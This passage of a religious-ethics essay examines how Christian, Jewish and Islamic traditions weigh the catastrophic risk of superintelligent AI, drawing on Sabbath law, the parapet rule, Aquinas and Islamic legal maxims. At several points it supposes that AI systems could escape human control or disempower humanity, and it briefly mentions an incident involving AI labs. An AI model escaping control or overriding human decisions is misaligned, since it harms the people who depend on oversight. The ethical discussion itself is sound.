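Roser is mostly writing about how people do good, whereas precautions against AI catastrophe are about not doing harm. A woman can stop optimising her charitable giving and leave the results to God without endangering anybody. She has no right to be equally relaxed about a danger she imposes on other people, because they haven't agreed to share her trust. Roser also qualifies his argument, noting that the Bible approves of planning too and that most people who reject effective altruism do so from habit, not trust in God.

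Roser's examples may be a stronger argument against building superintelligence than against making it safe. Companies that hope to cure every disease and direct the world's economy with one machine want far more control than any safety researcher does, and for them, stopping would be an act of renunciation. His argument is still a reason for Christians to be wary of the most ambitious safety plans, such as a world government that monitors every computer.

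### Wygnanski on hope beyond history

People can agree that they ought to protect future generations and still not do so. Wygnanski (2024), in *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger’s Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity’s Future*, finds each of the usual motives weak. Future people can't repay us, so self-interest gives us little reason to protect them. Sympathy usually depends on meeting someone, or at least knowing that they exist. Group loyalty fades as the group gets larger. Moral principles are uncertain when applied to people who may never be born, and someone who isn't sure she owes the future a sacrifice is less likely to make it.

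He turns for a remedy to Joseph Ratzinger, the theologian who became Pope Benedict XVI. Ratzinger distrusted the hope that people could build a perfect world by their own planning. Because that world always belongs to some later generation, he compared those who live for it to Tantalus, who in Greek myth can never reach the fruit above him. Christians hope for eternal life with God, which is not a later stage of history. In Ratzinger's view, it already touches the present whenever people act with love and justice.

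Wygnanski thinks this hope can connect Christians with people who haven't been born. Christians believe they belong to the Body of Christ, a community that includes believers of every era. Ratzinger held that people remain bound after death to those they left behind, and asked how someone could be at peace while others still suffered because of him. If so, a person alive today has a lasting relationship with anyone who might suffer in 2200 because of a decision made now, however many people are alive then.

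Wygnanski says he is offering a motive and doesn't claim to have found a new moral standard. Whether the motive works depends on how believers behave, and the evidence isn't encouraging. In 2022 the Pew Research Center found that highly religious Americans were less likely than others to consider climate change a serious problem, although party politics explained much of the difference. Hope of heaven can also make the end of life on Earth easier to accept, as Scheffler feared. Ratzinger would have called that a misunderstanding of Christian hope. But belief in heaven alone doesn't seem to produce a connection with future people, so a preacher who wants Wygnanski's result will probably have to teach that connection explicitly.

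### What churches have written about AI

Most church documents on AI are about human dignity, work, truth and war. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, also mentions extinction. Its passage on autonomous weapons reports that some AI researchers fear an "existential risk" to whole regions or even to humanity. It says this danger deserves serious attention, but calls the misuse of AI by people with bad intentions a more immediate concern.

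That passage appeals to concern for living people, especially civilians and children in wartime. Elsewhere the note says a good deal about virtue. It asks for responsibility and what Pope Francis called wisdom of the heart, and it warns that people who treat AI as a substitute for God will become enslaved to their own work. It also insists that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it, which gives Catholics a reason to reject machines as humanity's heirs. The note says little about consent to risk or a debt to past generations.

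Francis had come closer to the idea of disempowerment when he spoke to G7 leaders in June 2024. He told them that people would have no hope if they lost the ability to decide about their own lives and had to depend on the choices of machines. Someone can accept this without believing that AI will kill anybody.

Leo XIV has made AI a theme of his papacy from the beginning. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) dealt with the treatment of factory workers, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. A year later he issued an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, which the Vatican announced in *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He signed it on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum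 Novarum*. The date places AI in a tradition of teaching about what powerful employers owe to the people who depend on them. That tradition starts from the dignity of people alive now, and Catholics can use it to object to disempowerment as well as unemployment.

Protestants disagree about how worried to be. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its signatories believe that God made humans in his image and gave them alone stewardship of the Earth, so they reject any use of technology to take that stewardship away. But they don't treat extinction as a danger. They write that they don't fear the future, because nothing people make can defeat God's plan or replace humans as his image-bearers. This resembles the objection from providence,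 although the signatories also want people to remain morally responsible for what AI does, including in war.

Six years later, in May 2025, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sounded more alarmed in a letter to President Trump. They supported AI that cures diseases and solves practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Both the benefits and the danger they had in mind concern people alive now.

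Other Protestant leaders have focused on ordinary regulation. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2024. Its principles include transparency, impartiality and privacy. They protect people who use AI today, but they don't address extinction. In June 2023 the central committee of the World Council of Churches, whose members include many Protestant and most Orthodox churches, issued a statement on the unregulated development of AI.

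Orthodox Christians can also draw on *For the Life of the World*, a broader statement of social teaching from 2020 that Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew commissioned. AI isn't its main subject, but it describes the created world as a gift that people should offer back to God, and it recommends self-restraint in using that gift. An Orthodox argument about AI could begin there, and would rest more on inheritance and virtue than on the danger to people alive now.

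The concern for consent is easier to find in the Statement on Superintelligence than in church documents. Paolo Benanti and Walter Kim endorsed the statement's demand for public support.

### What Christians can take from the secular arguments

Christians can accept the argument from danger to people alive now almost as it stands, since it rests on little more than the duty to protect one's neighbours from being killed. They would add that death isn't the worst thing that can happen to someone. The church honours martyrs who chose to die rather than save themselves by doing wrong, so fear of extinction can't justify every means of preventing it.

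Christians can use Shulman and Thornley's calculations, which value a life at $7 million, to choose between permissible ways of saving lives, but not to justify killing anyone. Many will dislike this valuation because someone made in God's image has no price. But a parish council makes much the same kind of judgement about small risks when it decides how much to spend on fire doors, and Aquinas's demand for proportion between good and harm also requires some kind of comparison.

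Shulman and Thornley count only American lives in their cost-benefit analysis because they are advising the American government. Christians would want to count people in other countries too, since the hero of the parable about loving one's neighbour is a foreigner. Economists also tend to find lower values for life in poor countries, where people have less money to spend on safety. Christians have good reason to reject those differences and use the same value for a life in every country.

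Bostrom's hope that superintelligence could let people live for 1,400 years doesn't obviously conflict with Christian belief. Jesus healed the sick, churches run hospitals, and in Genesis Methuselah lives to 969. But Christians don't usually think a life gets better in proportion to its length. In his encyclical *Spe salvi* (2007), Benedict XVI wrote that people want to put off death as long as they can, but that living this life forever would seem more like a curse than a gift. For Aquinas, complete happiness consists in seeing God, and extra years on Earth don't bring it about.

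This weakens Bostrom's calculation but doesn't refute it. If a Christian thinks the long life would be only twice as good as an ordinary one, the same arithmetic would still allow a risk of up to 50%. Her stronger objections are that the gamble is made with other people's lives, and that the doctrine of double effect allows a foreseen harm only when there is no safer way to achieve the good. Bostrom would have to show that patience or narrower medical AI couldn't achieve nearly as much. But the Christian must also consider the patients who would die during a delay, since Christians have a duty to heal as well as a duty not to kill.

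A Christian can be stricter about consent than a secular critic of AI companies. Aquinas thought that people don't own their lives and may not end them, so a person's consent to a danger doesn't always make it acceptable. Brave people may still risk their lives in a good cause, as a firefighter does. But even a unanimous vote of 8 billion people wouldn't authorise a reckless gamble with the human race. Public support would then be necessary but not sufficient for building superintelligence.

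Christians can defend duties to past generations more easily than secular philosophers can, because they reject Epicurus's claim that the dead no longer exist. On their view, a mason who worked on Cologne Cathedral in 1300 can still be wronged, and most Catholics would say that he can still pray for the people who look after it. But if he was a good Christian, he hoped above all for heaven, and human extinction wouldn't take that from him, so his complaint would be that his descendants had thrown away a gift they were supposed to pass on.

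Of these arguments, the appeal to civilizational virtue is perhaps the most familiar to Christians, who have long counted prudence, patience and humility as virtues. But they would question Ord's confidence that humanity can mature by its own efforts, because most Christians think people need God's help to become good. Ratzinger would have warned that a plan to secure humanity's whole future can also be proud. The risk of pride is a reason to distrust anyone, including a safety campaigner, who claims that the future depends on giving him more power, but it is not a reason to neglect safety.

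## Jewish and Islamic ethics on danger to life

Aquinas offers little guidance on dangers that seldom lead to harm, but rabbis and Muslim jurists have argued about them for centuries, mostly in cases about sick people, open wells and unfenced roofs. None of these cases involves AI, so applying them to it is an inference that another scholar in the same tradition might reject.

### Breaking the Sabbath to save a life

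Jewish law forbids many kinds of work on the Sabbath, and in the Torah a deliberate breach is a capital crime. But the duty to save life, called *pikuach nefesh*, overrides the Sabbath. The Talmud, the main record of early rabbinic debate, gives several reasons for this in tractate Yoma (85a–b, translated in Sefaria's *343*). Rabbi Shimon ben Menasya argued that people should break one Sabbath for a man so that he can keep many others. Shmuel, a third-century teacher in Babylonia, preferred a verse from Leviticus that says a person shall "live by" the commandments, and added that nobody should die by them.

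Shmuel's reason applies more widely because his verse also covers cases where nobody knows whether a life is in danger, as the Steinsaltz Center explains. A man under a rockslide may already be dead, in which case he won't keep any more Sabbaths, but people who waited to find out might be letting him die. Rabbi Akiva reached the same result from the law that a householder may kill a burglar who tunnels in at night, even though he can't be sure the burglar would have killed him. If people may even kill when the danger is uncertain, Akiva argued, they may surely break the Sabbath. Sefaria's *Pikuach Nefesh* includes this argument, along with the rule that only idolatry, sexual sins and murder remain forbidden when a life is at stake.

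Even a small chance of saving a life can justify breaking the Sabbath. In most doubtful cases, rabbis assume whatever is true of the majority. If nine of a town's ten butchers are kosher, for example, they may treat a stray piece of meat as kosher. Sefaria's *Acceptable Risk* quotes Shmuel's statement that the Sages didn't follow the majority when a life was at stake. In a Talmudic example, a building collapses on one member of a group of nine gentiles and one Jew. Rescuers should dig, even though there is only a one-in-ten chance that the victim is Jewish. The example assumes that only a Jew's life justified breaking the Sabbath, a limit that rabbis today don't apply in practice.

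Whether the duty covers future dangers is a harder question. In the eighteenth century, Rabbi Ezekiel Landau of Prague considered whether surgeons in London could dissect a dead man to learn how to treat others with his illness. He thought saving life would justify the dissection only if a patient at hand might benefit. If possible future patients were enough, he argued, people would be allowed to prepare medicines every Sabbath in case someone fell ill.

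On Landau's view, an engineer probably couldn't work on AI safety on the Sabbath, because the possible victims of a future system aren't like a patient at hand. The restriction has limited effect, since Landau was deciding when danger to life overrides other commandments, and an engineer can work from Sunday to Thursday without breaking any.

### The roof parapet

Another law applies before anyone is in danger. Deuteronomy 22:8 requires anyone who builds a new house to put a parapet around the roof, so that nobody falls off and brings bloodguilt on the house. People in the ancient Near East worked and slept on their flat roofs. The owner must build the parapet even if no one has ever fallen, and he can't excuse himself by saying he didn't push anyone.

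Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier of Jewish law, extended the rule to anything likely to kill a person who stumbles. In the translation on Sefaria, he says that someone with a well in his courtyard must cover it or surround it with a wall ten handbreadths high, and that people must remove any obstruction that endangers life. Most visitors never stumble into a well, so the duty applies even when any particular visitor is unlikely to die.

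The law of the parapet seems to be the closest match in Jewish law to the position of an AI company. The company has built something that may kill people, and others will be exposed to it whether they like it or not. If the law applies, the company must make the system safe or get rid of it before the first accident. Christians who follow Riedener reach a similar conclusion from the duty not to kill carelessly. The Jewish version has the advantage that it directly requires precautions, so nobody has to show first that carelessness is a kind of killing.

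The parapet law binds owners, but Leviticus 19:16 forbids anyone to stand idly by a neighbour's blood. The Talmud applies this verse to someone who sees another person drowning. It's less clear what the verse requires of someone who reads about AI in the newspaper and has no particular way to help.

### Risks that everyone takes

If people had to remove every danger, they couldn't keep a ladder or cross a road. The rabbis therefore allowed some risks, quoting Psalm 116:6, "The Lord preserves the simple." Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Shomer Peta'im Hashem (1)* describes a case in the Talmud where Rabbi Eliezer allowed people to eat figs and grapes at night without checking them, despite the worry that snakes left venom in food.

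Bleich (2003), an Orthodox scholar of Jewish law, explains that risks people generally ignore are too small to count legally as danger. Someone who takes risks that prudent people avoid can't claim the same protection. OU Torah's *Shomer Peta'im Hashem* limits the permission to take risks to minimal dangers that end in disaster in a negligible number of cases. It allows slightly higher risks for the sake of a livelihood, but never a direct and immediate risk to life. The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham says that nobody can set a precise threshold, and that the usual standard is how a reasonable person behaves.

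Jewish law has no number to compare with a 1% chance of AI catastrophe. Nearly all rabbis permit driving, so its risk is a useful comparison. At the American rate, a person has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying in a car accident in ten years, or about 0.8% over eighty years. A defender of AI companies could therefore say that reasonable people already accept a 1% risk.

The comparison with driving is weaker than it looks, because the 0.8% is the total for tens of thousands of journeys, each with a tiny risk, and a driver who becomes worried can stop. If superintelligence brought a 1% risk within ten years, that risk would be hard to call negligible, because it would be ten times that of driving over the same period and people couldn't opt out.

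The Chicago Rabbinical Council notes that an act may become forbidden as people grow more concerned about its danger. Many people are now concerned about AI, if the polls are right. But *Danger to Life Supersedes Shabbat*, a short guide to Sabbath law, treats an illness as dangerous if doctors think so and people drop everything to deal with it. By that standard, the public doesn't yet treat AI as a danger to life, since people mostly carry on as usual.

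A test based on public attitudes can also go badly wrong. Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, perhaps the most influential American authority on Jewish law in the twentieth century, urged people not to smoke but wouldn't declare it forbidden, because so many people were willing to take the risk. *Rabbis Condemn Smoking* describes this as the main obstacle to a ban in Jewish law. Smoking kills far more than 1% of lifelong smokers. If public acceptance could excuse that risk, it might also excuse the risk from AI, and a company could make its product permissible by persuading people not to worry.

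Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Shomer Peta'im Hashem (2)* discusses whether the psalm permits people to overlook a real danger or assumes that there isn't one. On the second reading, the fact that many people do something is only evidence that it is safe, and better evidence can overrule it. This reading seems better suited to AI, since nobody can learn from experience that superintelligence is harmless. It also leaves little excuse for developers who have published their own estimates of the danger, because they are hardly "the simple" whom the psalm says God protects.

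### Closing the Temple doors

Bleich calls it hubris to do something reckless and count on God's mercy. The Talmud (Pesachim 64b) discusses whether people may rely on miracles when it describes the crowds that brought Passover lambs to the Temple in Jerusalem. People entered in three groups, and the doors closed when the courtyard was full. Abaye thought the doors closed by themselves, so the priests could let people in and rely on a miracle. Rava thought the priests closed them, because people shouldn't rely on miracles. The same page records that an old man was once crushed to death in the courtyard.

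Jewish law nearly always follows Rava when he disagrees with Abaye, and later rabbis often repeat the rule that one shouldn't rely on miracles. Rava believed in God's protection as much as Abaye did, but he wanted someone to control the crowd. A Jew who believes that God will preserve humanity can likewise want someone to inspect AI laboratories.

Trust in God doesn't have to produce complacency. In *The creeping dangers of AI*, Goldschmidt writes as president of the Conference of European Rabbis about governments recognizing the need for regulation. The article's summary urges readers to have faith that the world is developing for the good. Someone can have that faith and still see the need for regulation, as long as the faith doesn't become a reason to delay it.

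### Golems and laboratories

Jewish writers on AI often turn to the golem, an artificial man that a rabbi brings to life with a holy name. Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, quotes a story that the eighteenth-century rabbi Yaakov Emden heard from his father. Their ancestor Eliyahu Ba'al Shem made a golem that kept growing. Fearing it would destroy the world, he tore the name from its forehead, and the golem scarred his face before it crumbled into dust.

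Rabbi Tzadok of Lublin concluded that people should make such a creature only for a particular need and destroy it immediately afterwards. This would be a severe rule for AI companies, which sell general-purpose systems and keep them running. But Rabbi Tzadok recorded this conclusion in a journal of his dreams, so it isn't settled law.

Grossman also reports a much more permissive view from Yuval Cherlow, an Israeli rabbi who writes on ethics. Cherlow holds that scientific research is generally allowed unless someone can point unambiguously to the harm it will cause. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophe, so on this view the research may go on. But Cherlow was answering a question from 2017, and he didn't think anyone would ever build AI as intelligent as a human. The parapet law seems to put the burden of proof on the laboratory instead, at least once it has built something dangerous.

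Jewish leaders said little about AI and Jewish law until recently, according to J. The Jewish News of Northern California. Rabbi Max Hollander complains in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence* (eJewishPhilanthropy, November 2026) that Jews discuss what makes humans special and neglect whether AI is safe. He cites OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and a rabbinic commentary on Ecclesiastes in which God warns Adam not to destroy the world, because nobody will come after him to repair it. Hollander thinks the golem's most important feature was that its maker could stop it. He urges Jews to lobby, vote and sign petitions for regulation, and describes guarding the future as a religious imperative.

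Hollander's opinion piece doesn't mention *pikuach nefesh* or the parapet. Those laws would strengthen his case, because a story about Adam doesn't show how much danger is too much. *AI, Autonomous Machines & Halakhah* (Nevins, 2019) is closer to a ruling, because it is a responsum, or formal legal opinion, by a Conservative rabbi on the ethics of machines. It predates the incidents that worry Hollander by several years.

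Other Jewish writers worry about power. VINnews' *The Netziv’s Warning About ChatGPT and AI’s Future* (2026) draws on the Netziv, a nineteenth-century rabbi who thought the builders of the Tower of Babel wanted to control everyone. The article compares them to the few companies and governments that might use AI to shape what billions of people see and do. The comparison gives Jews a reason to object to disempowerment even if nobody dies. A more sceptical writer, in Reconstructing Judaism's *The Power and Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, suspects that AI companies began to talk about existential danger just as the weaknesses of their models were becoming known.

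### What Jews can take from the secular arguments

Of the arguments for concern, Jews can most easily accept the one from danger to people alive now, but they would limit what people may do to reduce that danger. In a case from the Tosefta, an early rabbinic text, bandits threaten to kill a whole group of travellers unless they hand over one of the group to be killed. The travellers must refuse, even if all of them are killed. Like Christians, Jews can therefore use Shulman and Thornley's calculations only to choose between permissible ways of saving lives.

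The argument from consent needs more changes. Maimonides prescribed lashes for a man who ignores the Sages' safety rules and says that risking his own life is nobody else's business (Sefaria). A Jew who follows Maimonides can still object that AI companies haven't asked for anyone's consent but, like a follower of Aquinas, wouldn't think that consent alone could make a reckless danger acceptable.

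Duties to the past fit very well with Jewish ethics. In the Talmud, Honi meets a man planting a carob tree that won't bear fruit for seventy years. The man says that his ancestors planted for him, so he is planting for his descendants. This is nearly the same as Ord's idea of paying forward a debt. The covenant in Deuteronomy also includes people who were "not here" when Moses announced it, and the commandment to honour parents gives Jews a duty towards particular ancestors. But Ord's chain of generations includes the whole species, whereas the covenant at Sinai is between God and Israel. A Jew who feels bound to hand on the Torah has a strong reason to prevent extinction, though that reason would be just as strong if only the Jewish people were in danger.

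The rabbis were less confident than Frick that humanity is valuable in itself. The Talmud reports that the schools of Hillel and Shammai argued for two and a half years over whether it would have been better if God hadn't created human beings, and voted that it would have been better. They added that people, since they do exist, should examine their conduct. But the rabbis also derived a duty to have children from Isaiah's statement that God formed the earth "to be inhabited". Unlike a contractualist, a rabbi could therefore object to extinction even if everyone freely chose to have no children.

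Jews can accept the appeal to virtue as well, especially to humility. In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026), Rabbi Mordechai Lightstone warns that people who ascribe a soul to AI risk turning a sophisticated instrument into an idol. His warning is also a religious objection to machine successors, although it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks the machines are conscious.

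### Islam: one life and all of humanity

According to the Qur'an (5:32), God decreed to the Children of Israel that whoever kills one person, except as punishment for murder or for spreading corruption in the land, is like someone who has killed all of humanity, and that whoever saves one life is like someone who has saved all of humanity. The Mishnah, the oldest layer of the Talmud, has a very similar saying.

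The verse clearly supports saving lives, but it less clearly supports putting extinction first. If one death is like the death of everyone, a Muslim might ask why she should care more about AI than about a child with malaria. The best answer is probably that the verse condemns murder by comparing it with the worst thing imaginable. That comparison works only if killing everyone is the worst thing.

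Muslim jurists also work from general maxims. One of the best known, from a saying of the Prophet Muhammad, is that there should be neither harm nor the returning of harm. Another is that preventing harm comes before securing benefits. Jurists hold that the law as a whole protects five things: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Extinction would destroy all five. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, call the preservation of religion the paramount aim, so survival isn't the highest good for Muslims, just as it isn't for Christians who honour martyrs.

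Muslims also believe that God made people trustees of the earth. When God announces this in the Qur'an (2:30), the angels ask whether he will put someone there who will spread corruption and shed blood. A trustee answers to the owner for what he does with the property. AbuTaleb and colleagues apply this to engineers and executives, describing their technical decisions as a form of stewardship.

### A probable benefit and an uncertain harm

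AbuTaleb and colleagues set out a method that jurists use when something brings both benefit and harm. They model it on a verse in the Qur'an (2:219), which says that wine and gambling have some benefit but that their sin is greater. Before weighing benefit against harm, a jurist should consider the aims of the law, what the technology is, how it works in practice, its likely consequences and which needs are most urgent. Jurists don't do this weighing for things that are plainly forbidden.

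They apply the method to AI systems that issue fatwas, or religious rulings. These could help Muslims who live far from a qualified scholar, but they might also misapply texts and weaken people's ties with their teachers. They would therefore let AI assist scholars but not replace them. They don't work through the case of AI that might kill everyone. They say that definitive rulings for every case are beyond the paper's scope, and they warn non-specialists not to draw conclusions from the method alone. What follows therefore only sketches how a jurist might proceed.

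The maxim about preventing harm seems to favour stopping. Taken literally, though, it would also forbid surgery, and the verse on wine weighs the sin against the benefit. Al-Shatibi, a fourteenth-century jurist in Granada, considered how often an otherwise lawful act leads to harm. In his view, a man may not dig a pit behind a door where people will certainly fall into it in the dark, but he may dig a well where people hardly ever fall in, because a rare harm doesn't cancel an ordinary benefit. Jurists disagreed about acts that cause harm often but not usually.

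On that scale, a 1% chance of catastrophe looks rare, and even 10% isn't usual, so a developer could argue that the cures are probable and the disaster is not. But al-Shatibi's well endangers one person at a time, and people know from experience that accidents are rare, while nobody has that experience with superintelligence. AbuTaleb and colleagues also tell jurists to consider how many people a harm would affect, how severe it would be and whether there are alternatives. All three count against risking everyone's life if narrower medical AI could deliver many of the same cures.

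They give no formula for combining a low probability with an enormous harm, so two competent jurists could disagree about a 1% risk. Their conclusion that restraint is necessary when harm is "credible and far-reaching" favours caution. So does the principle of blocking the means to harm, which can justify restrictions even if the harm is neither immediate nor certain.

Islamic law also helps answer the question of who must act. Some duties, such as burying the dead, fall on the community. If enough people perform them, nobody else has to, but if no one does, everyone who could have helped is at fault. If protecting humanity from AI is a duty of this kind, a retired teacher doesn't need to work out her exact share. She only has to make sure that capable people are doing the work, or help if they aren't.

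### Tying the camel

Muslims believe that God decrees everything that happens, and critics sometimes accuse them of fatalism. The usual reply is a hadith (a report about the Prophet) collected by al-Tirmidhi. A man asked whether he should tie up his camel and trust in God, or leave it loose and trust in God. The Prophet told him to tie it up and trust in God.

An episode from about 639 is a closer parallel to AI catastrophe. The caliph Umar was travelling to Syria when he heard that plague had broken out there and decided to turn back. His commander Abu Ubayda asked whether he was running away from God's decree. Umar replied that he was running from God's decree to God's decree. He said that a man with camels in a valley with one green slope and one barren slope would be following God's decree whichever slope he grazed them on. On this view, precautions are also part of God's decree, so believing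 in the decree is no reason to skip them.

Another hadith says that if the Hour of judgement arrives while someone is holding a palm shoot, he should plant it if he can. A Muslim could argue that human history will end at the Hour, when God chooses, and that AI can't bring this forward, but given this hadith, that is a poor excuse for doing nothing.

### What Muslims can take from the secular arguments

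Muslims can accept the argument from danger to people alive now, since preserving life is one of the aims of Islamic law. They would be warier of Bostrom's hope for lives of 1,400 years. The Canadian Muslim Journal editorial *Humility or Hubris* (2026) likens the promise of escaping human frailty through technology to Satan's offer to Adam of a tree of immortality and a kingdom that never decays (Qur'an 20:120). This is an objection to wanting endless life too much, so it doesn't count against curing cancer.

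The Qur'an forbids people to throw themselves into destruction with their own hands (2:195), so a Muslim, like a Jew, would deny that consent makes every risk permissible. Islamic law also addresses risks imposed on others. AbuTaleb and colleagues cite a hadith that makes an unqualified person who practises medicine liable for the harm he causes. They regard AI as a tool, so they hold the people who build, deploy or use it liable. They also think it is wrong to knowingly expose others to foreseeable harm through negligence, and they object that a few mostly American companies control the technology while most Muslims live in developing countries. A global agreement that gave those countries no say would solve only part of the problem.

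A Muslim can owe gratitude to ancestors and have a duty to transmit the faith without thinking that the wishes of the dead have authority of their own. The Qur'an commands kindness to parents, and Muslims have preserved reports about the Prophet through long chains of named transmitters, with each generation obliged to pass them on accurately. But the Qur'an also criticises people who reject God's message because they prefer to follow their forefathers (2:170).

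The appeal to virtue is easier to accept. The Canadian Muslim Journal's main example is Iblis, the Qur'an's name for the devil, who refused to bow to Adam and said "I am better than him." The editorial argues that judging people's worth by how fast they compute shows the same pride. It also says that machines lack the spirit God breathed into human beings, so few Muslims who agree would accept machines as heirs. *Conscience after Code* similarly bases AI safety on qualities such as trustworthiness and awareness of God, and argues that external rules can't replace conscience. That is true of individuals, but an AI company also needs rules in case its engineers' consciences fail.

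The editorial, a commentary rather than a fatwa, responds to warnings of extinction. It cites Hinton's estimate of roughly 10% and supports global limits on superintelligence, independent safety audits and a role for faith communities. Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?* takes a more alarmed view, claiming a growing consensus in major technology centres that artificial creatures will soon replace humanity. Surveys don't support that claim, since most AI researchers think such an outcome unlikely.

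### Statements across religions

The clearest joint statement on catastrophic risk comes from Christian and Jewish leaders. According to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*, their moral red line is that people must not develop superintelligence until they agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". This is close to the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories treat public agreement as one condition among several. That suits religious traditions in which consent isn't enough.

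In April 2026 religious leaders met representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic in New York to begin work on a Faith-AI Covenant. Rabbi Joseph Potasnik quoted Moses' appeal to the Israelites to choose life, so that they and their offspring may live. The participants want a list of common principles, which may be hard to write. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that religious communities "see priorities differently".

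Religious groups have united more readily over weapons. In April 2026, faith leaders urged Congress to limit AI weapons (Axios, *Faith leaders urge Congress to limit AI weapons*, 2026). By August, religious groups were renewing their calls for nuclear disarmament because AI was making the nuclear threat more complicated (Letman, *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge*, 2026). Someone can support these campaigns without believing that AI will ever escape human control, because a nuclear war started by a computer error would also be a catastrophe.
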